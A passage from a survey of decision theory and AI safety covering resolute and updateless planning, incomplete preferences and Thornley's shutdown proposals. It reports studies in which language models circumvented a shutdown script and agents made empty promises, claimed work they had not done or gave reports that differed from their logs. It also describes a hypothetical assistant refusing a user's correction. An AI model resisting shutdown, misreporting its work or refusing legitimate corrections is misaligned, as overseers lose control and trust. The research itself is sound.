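The conservative approach doesn't help her either, since she prefers to deviate. It matters for planners with incomplete preferences, who may reach a choice where they prefer neither option to the other. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in breaking a plan at that point. He traces the approach to Rabinowicz, but notes that Rabinowicz stressed the weaker claim that a planner can rationally expect to keep its plan in such cases. A planner that can rely on this expectation doesn't need a rule against deviating.

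### Exploited without being irrational

Rabinowicz doubted that being open to exploitation proves anyone irrational. His example concerns a planner that expects its judgment to get worse. It thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash it into giving a certain claim only a 50% probability. It also thinks that, if this happens, the claim will really be 75% likely. A bookmaker offers three bets:

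- The planner pays 1 and receives 5 if the brainwashing happens.
- The planner pays 15 and receives 20 if the claim is true. The bookmaker refunds the 15 if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
- If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker pays the planner 10, and the planner owes 20 if the claim is true.

Each bet is fair by the planner's beliefs when the bookmaker offers it. If the brainwashing doesn't happen, the planner loses 1 on the first bet. If it does happen, the planner gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the other two together, for a net loss of 1. Foresight doesn't help, because a persistent bookmaker will offer the last bet in any case and the planner knows that it will accept, so refusing the earlier bets would gain it nothing. If the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet, the planner takes them all. Yet its beliefs are sensible, given what it expects. A resolute planner that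 sticks to its original beliefs takes the first two bets and refuses the last.

The recruit doesn't expect her judgment to get worse, so the comparison is imperfect. Rabinowicz adds the case of a couple with shared property. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter charges the wife to swap x for y, then the husband to swap y for z, then the wife to swap z for x. Neither has cyclic preferences or acts irrationally, but together they pay for three swaps and end up with x again.

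Rabinowicz thinks a planner's successive selves are in a similar position. The rational decision now depends on the planner's present beliefs and values. The planner should take into account whether it can control its later choices, but rationality does not require that it can. Rabinowicz regards resolve as a valuable ability that people have to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, and can improve with training. On this view, McClennen was right that resolute planners do better but wrong to suggest that everyone else is irrational.

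Resolve may also be hard to acquire on purpose. Etchart-Vincent compares it with the states that the philosopher Jon Elster thought people cannot reach by trying, such as falling asleep. She finds the comparison too pessimistic, since each temptation a person resists makes the next one easier to resist.

### Choosing among the plans one would keep

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz proposed a middle course that he called wise choice. The planner picks the best of the plans that it would carry out if it adopted them. In Safe and Start, a planner should start if it would continue after planning to, which gets it 5. If it would quit despite that plan, it should play safe and get 4.

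A sophisticated planner also predicts its later choices, but only from its preferences, as if adopting a plan made no difference to them. The wise planner predicts what it would do given the plan it had adopted, and it need not assume that it will choose rationally. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, explains that wise choice gives up both separability and the assumption, which resolute choice keeps, that a planner should choose the same way whether it decides everything at once or step by step. He adds that redescribing the decision problem can turn wise choice into sophisticated choice, though with some drawbacks and only within limits.

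Whether the dean can exploit a wise recruit depends on the recruit's resolve and on whether she judges it correctly. If she would refuse the third offer and knows it, she keeps the full professorship without paying. If she would give in and knows it, she pays the $20. If she overrates her resolve, she refuses to pay, then sees at the second offer that she won't hold out and takes the associate contract, which she likes less than keeping the full professorship and paying $20. If she underrates her resolve, she pays $20 to keep a contract she would have kept anyway.

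## 2023 to 2026: Resolute rules for artificial agents with incomplete preferences

The recruit who resists the dean must, at the third offer, refuse a contract she prefers to the one she holds. A planner avoids this difficulty if, when it could deviate, it has no preference between deviating and keeping to its plan. That can happen under incomplete preferences, where for some pairs of options the planner neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. AI safety researchers took up rules for such planners after 2023, when the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build artificial agents that let people switch them off.

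### A button and a missing preference

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Thornley's version of the problem. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In 2024 Thornley proved that ordinary preferences make the second requirement hard to meet. Suppose the chance that someone presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. The agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, trying to prevent the press 9.4 and trying to cause it 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the two values were reversed, the agent would try to cause the press. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent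 uses backward induction and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

Setting both values at exactly 10 would remove the agent's reason to interfere only until it found a way to achieve 10.1 while running. Thornley therefore wants a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. Someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference between them, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been indifferent, they would then prefer the egg.

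Call the egg A, the egg with an extra dollar A+, the egg with a dollar less A−, and the album B. The planner prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has no preference between B and any version of the egg. As Wentworth and Lorell explain in *Why Not Subagents?*, no single utility function fits such preferences. B would need the same utility as A and the same utility as A+, so A and A+ would have equal utility too. Two functions together can do it:

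| | A− | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Function 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 5 |

The planner prefers one option to another only if the first scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one.

### Two offers in a row

The planner starts with the egg, A. Someone offers to swap it for the album, B. If the planner accepts, the second offer is A+ for B in the improving sequence and A− for B in the worsening sequence. The planner knows both offers in advance.

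An agent that chooses at random whenever it lacks a preference may turn down the first offer in the improving sequence and keep A, when two trades would have brought it A+. In the worsening sequence, it may accept both offers and finish with A−, when it could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the worsening sequence in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

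John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that such planners should trade only for something they strictly prefer. This protects the planner in the worsening sequence, but in the improving one the planner refuses the album and ends up with A. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences tend not to last, because the planner would gain by committing in advance to accept the album with some probability. It would then sometimes end up with A+ instead of A. Each such commitment makes it behave more like a planner that prefers B to A.

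### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that a better rule removes the need for such commitments. Under his Caprice Rule, a planner doesn't make a sequence of trades if the result of another available sequence scores at least as high on all of the planner's utility functions and higher on at least one. The planner chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

In the improving sequence, the rule excludes keeping A, because A+ scores higher than A on both functions. The planner accepts the first offer, then keeps B or takes A+. In the worsening sequence, the rule excludes A−, so the planner either keeps A or swaps it for B and stops there.

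The planner's resolve affects its choice only at the second offer of the worsening sequence. With no history, it could choose either B or A−. Once it has given up A, it must keep B, because switching to A− would leave it with something worse than A. This violates separability, since the choice depends on an option that is no longer open. But the planner has no preference between B and A−, so its history only settles a choice that its preferences leave open, and Strotz's complaint about obeying a plan that is no longer the best doesn't apply.

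Thornley proved that this holds generally if the planner has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers will come and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the planner has turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The rule excludes Y only if the planner prefers X to Y, and excluding Y forces it to act against a preference only if it prefers Y to Z. If both are true, then by transitivity it also prefers X to Z. It therefore prefers X to both remaining options, and would not have turned X down if it had foreseen this choice.

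### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen formalized the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which he wrote during a 2023 research programme. He started from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The planner first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates anything it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated option. Suppose the planner prefers A+ to A, is indifferent between A and a painting, and has never compared the painting with A+. It drops A, and then the painting too.

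Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans and adds a tiebreaker:

- The planner considers only plans that are strongly maximal among those still open to it.
- Among these, it drops any plan that another available plan strictly beat at an earlier point.

In the improving sequence, the planner starts by dropping the plan to keep A, and may later choose B or A+. In the worsening sequence, it starts by dropping the plan that ends in A−. If it then swaps A for B, both B and A− pass the first test at the second offer because it prefers neither to the other, but A− fails the second test because the planner preferred A to it at the start. These results match those of the Caprice Rule.

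| How the planner chooses | Improving sequence: may end with | Worsening sequence: may end with |
|---|---|---|
| At random whenever it lacks a preference | A, B or A+ | A, B or A− |
| Trades only for what it prefers | A | A |
| Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality | B or A+ | A or B |

Petersen proved that a planner using his rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. This holds even for a naive planner, which chooses afresh at every step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the planner will do after it. He didn't need that condition for a sophisticated planner. He gave no proof for resolute planners because, by definition, they carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

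These results assume that preferences stay the same over time, so they don't help in Safe and Start. At time 1 the planner strictly prefers quitting, and neither rule requires acting against a strict preference.

### Permission to lose

Gustafsson lets planners break a plan when they have no preference either way, so on his view it is not irrational to take A− at the second offer of the worsening sequence. A planner could then choose rationally at every step and still end up a dollar poorer. Gustafsson counts this against the preferences that allowed it.

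Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what trained agents will do, so Thornley doesn't need to show that taking A− would be irrational. An argument common in AI safety predicts that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility, because any other agent would be open to sure losses. If an agent can avoid those losses by following the Caprice Rule, without acting against any of its preferences, the threat of loss gives it no reason to complete those preferences. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also treats this as a question about how to model future systems. He recommends using several kinds of model, and thinks that knowing what goals an AI system will have sometimes matters more than having a formal theory of its decisions.

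Thornley's reply defeats the prediction that capable agents must have complete preferences. But if Gustafsson is right, being rational won't make an agent stick to the rule, so designers who rely on the rule need evidence that training has made the agent follow it.

### Offers the planner doesn't expect

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come, and Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertainty. Suppose the second offer in the improving sequence has a 50% chance of coming, and the planner would take A+ with probability 0.8 if it came. Swapping the egg for the album is a lottery with a 40% chance of A+ and a 60% chance of B. If the planner prefers either the lottery or A, it takes the one it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

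A planner that doesn't know a second offer might come can miss A+. Thornley argues that this loss gives the planner no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed.

A designer or a training process could fill the gap to prevent the loss, even if the planner itself does not notice it. Thornley accepts this, but points out that it helps only if some sequences of offers are more common than others. Suppose that in half of all cases choosing B opens the way to A+, and in the other half choosing A opens the way to B+. A short-sighted planner that picks A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first kind of case made up 60%, always choosing B would cut the misses to 40%. Wentworth thinks that small decision trees hide how often this happens, because they leave out most of the trades that a larger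 world would offer. Thornley replies that designers who want the gap can choose not to fill it, though he is unsure whether training will leave it unfilled.

### Does a plan fill the gap?

Wentworth also questioned whether a planner that follows Petersen's rule still has incomplete preferences in any useful sense. As he understands the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In the shutdown case, it might choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

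Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. A planner that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same options again. He compared the planner to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it didn't prefer hay when it set off. According to Petersen, Thornley's proposal requires that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability from one acceptable course to another, or having several acceptable courses at the start.

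He also proved limits on how far repeated choice can narrow what the planner accepts. If unexpected choices bring no new outcomes, the planner keeps its full freedom to choose between the outcomes it first found acceptable. If they do bring new outcomes, it may have to reject an option that it doesn't rank below the alternative, but some freedom always remains. Suppose an agent can compare outcomes only if it shuts down at the same time in both, and it can collect 3 or 5 coins before an early shutdown, or 4 or 9 before a late one. It will reject the 3 and the 4, but it may still choose either 5 coins with an early shutdown or 9 with a late one.

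Wentworth replied that the agent's later behaviour is what matters. A safe agent should refuse to give anything up to change whether the button is pressed, but should still make sacrifices for better results within each case. Another critic added that in the improving sequence, the planner always accepts the first trade, although it has no preference between A and B. If B were an outcome in which someone pressed the button, the agent would reliably choose B over A to reach the option that follows B.

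Petersen conceded that his rule isn't sufficient for safe shutdown, which also depends on Thornley's requirements for choices under uncertainty, and that he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all these conditions would behave. His theorems show that a planner can keep incomplete preferences without sure losses, but they don't show that it will leave the shutdown button alone.

Wentworth's description fits a fully resolute planner better than an agent that follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. A resolute planner that set out to keep the album would refuse A+ when offered it. An agent following Petersen's rule may still take A+, because the rule excludes only plans to which the agent prefers some alternative.

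### Keeping a plan against a correction

Even this weaker commitment can make a planner resist instructions. Suppose an artificial assistant has time either to repair a program (A) or to write its manual (B), and has no preference between them. It starts on the manual. An hour later its user asks for the repair instead, but the assistant now has time only for a less thorough one (A−). Without the Caprice Rule it could agree, since it doesn't prefer the manual to the hurried repair. Under the rule it refuses, because it has already turned down a better repair. Petersen's extension of his rule to unforeseen options gives the same result. The rule protects the assistant from a trader who wants to leave it worse off, but it also makes the assistant refuse a user who has a good reason for the change.

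The conflict disappears if the request matters to the assistant. When the user has asked for a hurried repair, it need not be worse than a thorough one. Thorstad makes a related point about shutdown. His dog wants to eat something unpleasant from the ground but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent may want to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks it to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead models shutdown as a game in which a person sends a robot both their preferences and a command about shutting down, and the robot aims to satisfy the person's preferences. The robot's plan can then include shutting down on command, so that it keeps to the plan by stopping.

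Correcting the agent's preferences is harder. A planner that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist anyone who wants to reverse that preference, because afterwards it would choose Y. Thornley noticed that a planner with a gap in its preferences, such as no preference between X and Y, lacks this reason to protect the gap. If someone gives it a preference for X, it will choose X, which it doesn't mind now. This makes it easier to correct, but it may also fill the gap itself and stop being safe to shut down, which Thornley called a serious limitation. The philosopher Tim Williamson has argued that such planners will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead to choices elsewhere that look bad to them now.

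### The shutdown proposal in 2026

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. With some further conditions, he argues, such an agent ignores how likely each length is and tries to do as well as possible at every length. Suppose preventing the shutdown button from being pressed reduces what the agent achieves by 1, from 10 to 9 if it keeps running and from 4 to 3 if it shuts down. Prevention makes the agent worse off at both lengths, so it does not interfere with the button.

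To train such agents, Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues reduced an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose courses of the same length. In grid worlds, simple agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. Cullen and colleagues reported further results with the method in 2026.

Thorstad thinks solutions of this kind carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the agent perform worse. For example, an agent that ignores how likely it is to keep running has no reason to use resources to avoid an accident that would end its work early. He also thinks the arguments for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown need stronger assumptions and more evidence.

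Much of the existing evidence comes from language models and concerns their behaviour, not the structure of their preferences. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, the OpenAI models got round it 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three models how to shut themselves down, or why they should, removed the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

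### Choosing a policy before learning anything

AI safety researchers often discuss resolute choice under the name "updatelessness", as Petersen notes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, goes further than McClennen's theory. An updateless planner uses the beliefs it had before observing anything to choose a policy, with an action for everything it might observe, and then follows that policy.

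The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the planner for $100. On tails, it pays the planner $10,000, but only if the planner would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying now only loses the planner $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

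| Planner | Learns the rules before the toss | Learns the rules after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute | Pays, as planned | Has no plan to keep, so refuses |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays |

The resolute planner knows that the coin has landed heads and pays because it adopted a plan to do so. Thornley distinguishes resoluteness from updatelessness on the ground that a planner can change its beliefs and still stick to its plan. The updateless planner needs no earlier plan, because it judges the policy as if the coin had not yet landed. McClennen's remark that a planner may consider what it would have resolved to do comes close to the updateless approach.

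A planner that follows the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality refuses to pay, because it strictly prefers to keep its $100. Petersen's theorem for sophisticated planners covers cases where the chance of an event depends on what the planner will do later, but it guarantees only the best of the plans that the planner would carry out.

An updateless planner can also be harder to correct. If its operators discover a mistake in its goals, it uses the goals and beliefs it started with to judge a policy of accepting their correction. It will accept only if those goals already gave weight to the operators' requests, or if it thought from the start that the goals might be wrong and that its operators would be able to tell.

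## 2025 and 2026: What a plan-keeping machine must still know about itself

An updateless planner chooses a policy and then acts on it, so it never has to predict what it will want once it has learned more. A resolute planner also needs fewer such predictions than a sophisticated one. But both still need to know whether they can carry out a plan, will remember it and will stick to it, because a plan is of little use otherwise.

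### Five kinds of self-knowledge

| What the planner might know | Sophisticated planner | Resolute planner | What a designer could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its later preferences | Needs them for every point it might reach | Needs few or none | A rule that keeps the plan whatever the planner then prefers |
| Its abilities | Needs them | Needs them | A list of its tools and of the times when it will run |
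| How reliably it keeps plans | Needs to know only that it will act on its later preferences | Needs an estimate | A success rate from tests |
| Its current plan | Can work it out again | Needs a record | A store of adopted plans |
| When to reconsider | Can decide afresh at each step | Needs a rule | Conditions that reopen a plan |

Resolve mainly saves the planner from forecasting its preferences. In Safe and Start, a planner that keeps to the plan it prefers at time 1, like Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, doesn't have to know that it will later prefer to quit. In a larger tree, it can ignore many such facts. Other kinds of plan-keeping still require part of the forecast. If McClennen's planner may adopt only plans that serve both its present and later selves, it has to know how the later self will rank the plans. In Jaffray's justifiable choice, each self still anticipates what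 the later ones will choose.

Every planner needs to know what it is able to do. If a planner is unable to continue, a decision tree that includes Continue as an option is inaccurate, however firm the planner's resolve.

A sophisticated planner that forgets its plan can solve the rest of the tree again and reach the same choice, because its plan contained only what it would choose anyway. A resolute planner has to remember its plan, because if it forgets the plan at time 1, it compares 6 with 5 and quits. An updateless planner doesn't need a record of the plan, but it has to know what it wanted and believed at the start, because it works out its policy from those preferences and beliefs.

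A resolute planner also needs a rule for when to reopen its plans, because solving the problem again at every step would expose it to the preferences it means to resist. In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, the programmer sets the conditions for reopening a plan. The machine doesn't have to know why those conditions are good, but it has to detect when one of them holds.

### How reliable a planner has to be

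In Safe and Start, starting is worth 3 + 2q to a planner that will continue with probability q, so starting beats the 4 from Safe only if q exceeds one half. The table gives the time-0 value of what three planners do.

| True value of q | Assumes it will continue, so starts | Assumes it will quit, so takes Safe | Knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.8 |

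A planner that assumes q is 1 does as well as one that knows q, as long as it is fairly reliable. It doesn't need a self-model on this point, but it has no protection if the assumption is false.

A planner that estimates q only has to put it on the correct side of one half. If it continues 90% of the time but estimates 60%, it still starts, as it should. A wrong decision loses it the difference between 3 + 2q and 4, which is small when q is close to one half. A planner that takes Safe because it estimates q at 0.4 loses 0.2 if q is really 0.6, and 0.8 if q is really 0.9.

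A designer can measure q instead. A planner that takes Safe never learns what it would have done at time 1, but a designer can make it start and watch. The designer has to let the planner adopt the plan first, or the test will measure only what the planner would choose without one. A small number of tests may also mislead. If q is really 0.7, there is about a 5% chance that the planner will continue in ten or fewer of twenty tests, and the designer will then see no reason to let it start.

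A measured average can hide differences that the planner itself could detect. Suppose q is 0.95 on half of occasions and 0.35 on the other half. The designer measures 0.65 and builds in a rule to start, which is worth 4.3 on average. A planner that could tell the occasions apart would start when q is 0.95 and take Safe otherwise, for an average of 4.45. The measurement can also go out of date. If q falls from 0.65 in testing to 0.4 in use, the rule to start is worth only 3.8, and the planner would do better with Safe.

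The threshold is one half only for these payoffs. In general, the planner should start if q exceeds (S − A)/(K − A), where S is the value of the safe course, K is the value of the plan if the planner keeps it, and A is the value if the planner abandons it. For Hammond's potential addict, A is very low. If A were −95 instead of 3, the threshold would be 99/100. It takes many tests to show that a planner is that reliable, because one that failed 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time.

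Long plans are harder to keep. If a planner has a 95% chance of doing the right thing at each step, independently of the others, its chance of getting fourteen steps right is 49%. A planner that looks reliable at any one step may therefore fall below the threshold over a whole task.

### Preferences, errors, lost memory and retraining

All the planner's reasons for quitting at time 1 contribute to q, and resolve deals with only one of them.

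- **Changed preferences:** it remembers its plan and could continue, but would rather quit.
- **Error:** it means to continue and does something else, for example by calling the wrong tool.
- **Lost memory:** it no longer knows that it had a plan, so it makes a fresh choice.
- **Retraining:** its developers have altered it since time 0, and what it learned in its earlier form no longer fully applies.

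Suppose a planner never loses its resolve but remembers its plan only 60% of the time and, when it remembers, carries it out correctly 80% of the time. If it quits in all other cases, q is 0.48 and starting is worth 3.96, so it should take Safe despite its perfect resolve.

Quitting looks the same from outside whatever its cause, but a designer can test for each cause separately. Reminding the planner of its plan at time 1 should make it continue more often if it quits because it forgets. Lowering the reward for quitting from 6 to 4 removes the temptation, so a planner that still quits just as often probably does so for some other reason. A better plan store helps with forgetting but not with temptation, and stronger resolve can make an error worse if the planner holds on to a plan it has misread.

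Retraining is the most awkward cause, because it can change a planner's preferences, abilities and tendency to keep plans at once. Earlier test results then describe a system that its developers have replaced. It is also not obvious that the new version should keep the old one's plans. If developers retrain an assistant to stop it from doing something, keeping an earlier plan to do that thing would defeat the purpose of the retraining.

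### Whether a planner can predict what it is deciding

The calculation with q assumes that a planner can assign probabilities to its own choices. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn have argued that it can't, or at least shouldn't, while it is deliberating about them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Spohn starts from the idea that a person's probability for an event shows in the odds at which they would bet on it. Someone who thinks an event 50% likely should regard 2 as a fair price for a bet that pays 4, and 0.5 as a fair price for one that pays 1. Suppose the planner in Safe and Start is at time 1, where quitting is worth 6 and continuing 5, and someone offers it bets that it will continue. If a bet costs 2 and returns 4, continuing becomes worth 7, so the planner should buy the bet and continue. If the bet costs 0.5 and returns 1, continuing is worth only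 5.5, so it should refuse the bet and quit. The odds are the same in both cases, but the planner's choice depends on the net gain. It therefore has no steady betting rate for its own act and, on this view, no probability for it either.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument. Suppose someone offers the planner at time 1 a bet that pays 4 if it quits. It prefers quitting and can quit and collect, so it should be willing to pay any price up to 4. If its betting rate equals its probability of quitting, it is certain that it will quit. But Levi also holds that an act the agent is certain it won't perform isn't among its options. Continuing would then not be an option, and neither would any inferior act in any choice. A theory of rational choice would never rule anything out, because only the best acts would be available. Levi avoids this result by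 denying that agents assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing among.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replies that Levi shows only that the planner would accept quitting together with betting on quitting, not that it would accept the bet by itself. He compares the planner to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. A planner with any doubt about whether it would quit shouldn't pay 4 for a bet that returns at most 4. Rabinowicz accepts that agents lack betting rates for the acts they are choosing between. He concludes that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, since offering a bet changes the agent's motives.

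Levi answered that an agent who controls both the act and the bet has no room for such doubt. If the agent does have doubts, it doesn't fully control the act and isn't deliberating about it. He accepted that an agent can coherently have these probabilities, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" because they can't help it work out which option is best.

Spohn also objected that probabilities for one's own choices are useless, and Rabinowicz gives three replies. First, a planner may have good evidence about its choice before it deliberates, and starting to deliberate is no reason to discard that evidence. Second, low probabilities can save effort, because the planner has little reason to examine an unattractive option that it will almost certainly not choose. Third, these probabilities help explain why some decisions are unstable, as when leaning towards one act is evidence that the other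 would have been better. These replies do not show that a planner needs such probabilities to choose well, but they suggest that having them is harmless.

A planner deciding whether to start needs to know whether the argument also applies to later choices. Levi says it doesn't. An agent at the first stage of a decision, he holds, may well have probabilities for what it will choose at the second stage, and can regard its own later choices much as it regards other people's. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered extending the argument to later choices, but Rabinowicz finds this extension far harder to accept. He points out that a bet offered today on a future act also gives the agent a new motive to perform it, so an argument from such effects would threaten all self-prediction. One way to block the extension is to imagine a bet that the agent forgets as soon as it takes it,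 so that the bet can't influence the later act. This doesn't work for a present choice, because the agent has no time to forget.

At time 0, Levi's view allows the planner to assign q, its probability of continuing given that it starts, but not an overall probability of continuing. The planner can continue only if it has started, so the overall probability is q multiplied by its probability of starting. If it put q at 0.8 and the overall probability at 0.4, it would imply that it was 50% likely to start, while it is still deliberating about whether to start. Comparing 3 + 2q with 4 requires only q.

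On Levi's account, the ban doesn't cover q, even if a resolute planner objects that it chooses a whole plan at time 0, so that continuing is already part of its present choice. Levi counts an act as an option only if the agent fully believes that choosing it will bring it about. A planner that sometimes quits can't believe this of the plan to start and continue. At time 0 it can choose only to start and to adopt the plan, and q is the chance that adopting the plan will lead it to continue.

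Other philosophers have also disputed the ban on predicting present choices. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) tries to rebut the main arguments for the ban and suggests several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own present choices. Liu and Price defend a core of the ban in *Heart of DARCness* and trace some of the disagreement to how the two sides use their terms.

According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a decision also gives people a view of their own future, but that view rests on their reasons for acting, not on evidence about what is likely. The paper imagines a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists control through a brain chip. When they announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer can predict the walk from that evidence, without deciding to take it. For a machine, this distinction means that "I will continue" may report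 a decision and carry no information about q. Anyone who wants to know q has to look at what the machine does.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some of the best evidence comes from agents that lack the means to do what they say. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested agents in which a language model reads a user's message and may call software tools before it replies. Such an agent doesn't run again until the user writes, unless its operators have given it a scheduler. Without one, its offer to send a reminder tomorrow is what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment. In terms of Safe and Start, its q is 0 regardless of its preferences or resolve.

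They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as asking the agent to send a reminder, report when a program finishes running, or remember an allergy next time. They put each request to four small open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) under five setups and two agent personas, with and without a short description of what the agent could do between messages. This produced 23,440 responses. A response failed if the agent made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something a tool could do but didn't call the tool.

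| What the agent had | Share of responses that failed, with no description |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory store | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

The agents without tools often recognized their limits. In 41.2% of their responses, they openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. Agents with the right tool didn't always use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed a call to the scheduler came without one.

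These rates depend on which requests the researchers used and how they judged the responses. Just over half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and the rest came from recordings of voice-assistant commands. Agents without tools failed on 51.7% of the template requests and 26.2% of the recorded ones. The language model that judged the responses also counted too many as failures. Allowing for its false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more.

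An agent's operators know whether it has a scheduler, so its designer can easily supply this self-knowledge. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of doing so: describing the agent's situation to it, giving it firm instructions about when to call a tool and when to say no, and having a separate program check each reply and send the bad ones back to the model to rewrite.

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
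|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Give instructions | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

The description helped agents that could not follow up, because they stopped offering to. It made no measurable difference to agents with a scheduler, which also had to act on the information. Checking worked best and required the least self-knowledge from the agent, because the checking program held the knowledge. But rewriting a reply only withdraws the promise, and the user still has no reminder.

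OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of responses without tools and never claimed to have done something it hadn't. It mostly declined or asked questions. It also graded its own answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that stronger models have much better knowledge of what they can't do.

Tang and colleagues contrast their work with other studies from 2026 in which the agent could have done what it promised. Shin found that agents accept an instruction about how to work and break it in the same turn. The benchmarks PM-Bench and TriggerBench test whether an agent remembers to act on an intention when the time comes. Shi and colleagues found that models break public promises when doing so benefits them, which looks more like a matter of preference than of memory. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claim to have finished work that they haven't, and Kraishan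 and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports differ from the logs of what they did. An agent that estimated q from its own reports would therefore overrate its reliability, so it or its designer should use the logs.

### Contracts, and who else must know the plan

When a planner makes a promise, the recipient also needs to estimate the planner's reliability. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this for resolute planners. Suppose a supplier and a customer have negotiated a contract. The customer can reject it, or accept it and do its part. If the customer accepts, the supplier can comply or exploit the customer. The payoffs here are made up for illustration.

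| Outcome | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Both comply | 5 | 5 |
| Supplier takes the money and delivers nothing | 8 | −10 |
| Supplier delivers a little less than it promised | 6 | 2 |

If we ignore the last row for now, the supplier does better by delivering nothing once the customer has accepted. A sophisticated supplier foresees this, and a customer who also foresees it rejects the contract. A resolute supplier compares whole plans. It gets 5 if it plans to comply, because the customer accepts, and 0 if it plans to deliver nothing, because the customer rejects. It therefore plans to comply, and does so even though it could then get 8 by delivering nothing. The supplier is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer who is moving to Florida, and the theorem supports the same conclusion as Gauthier's.

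The theorem has three conditions. Both parties must prefer mutual compliance to no deal, the customer must prefer no deal to being exploited, and the customer must know which plan the supplier has adopted before deciding whether to accept. The theorem depends most on the last condition. Sajja and colleagues think it can be reasonable where there is evidence of past conduct, or where both parties are AI agents and one can simulate the other.

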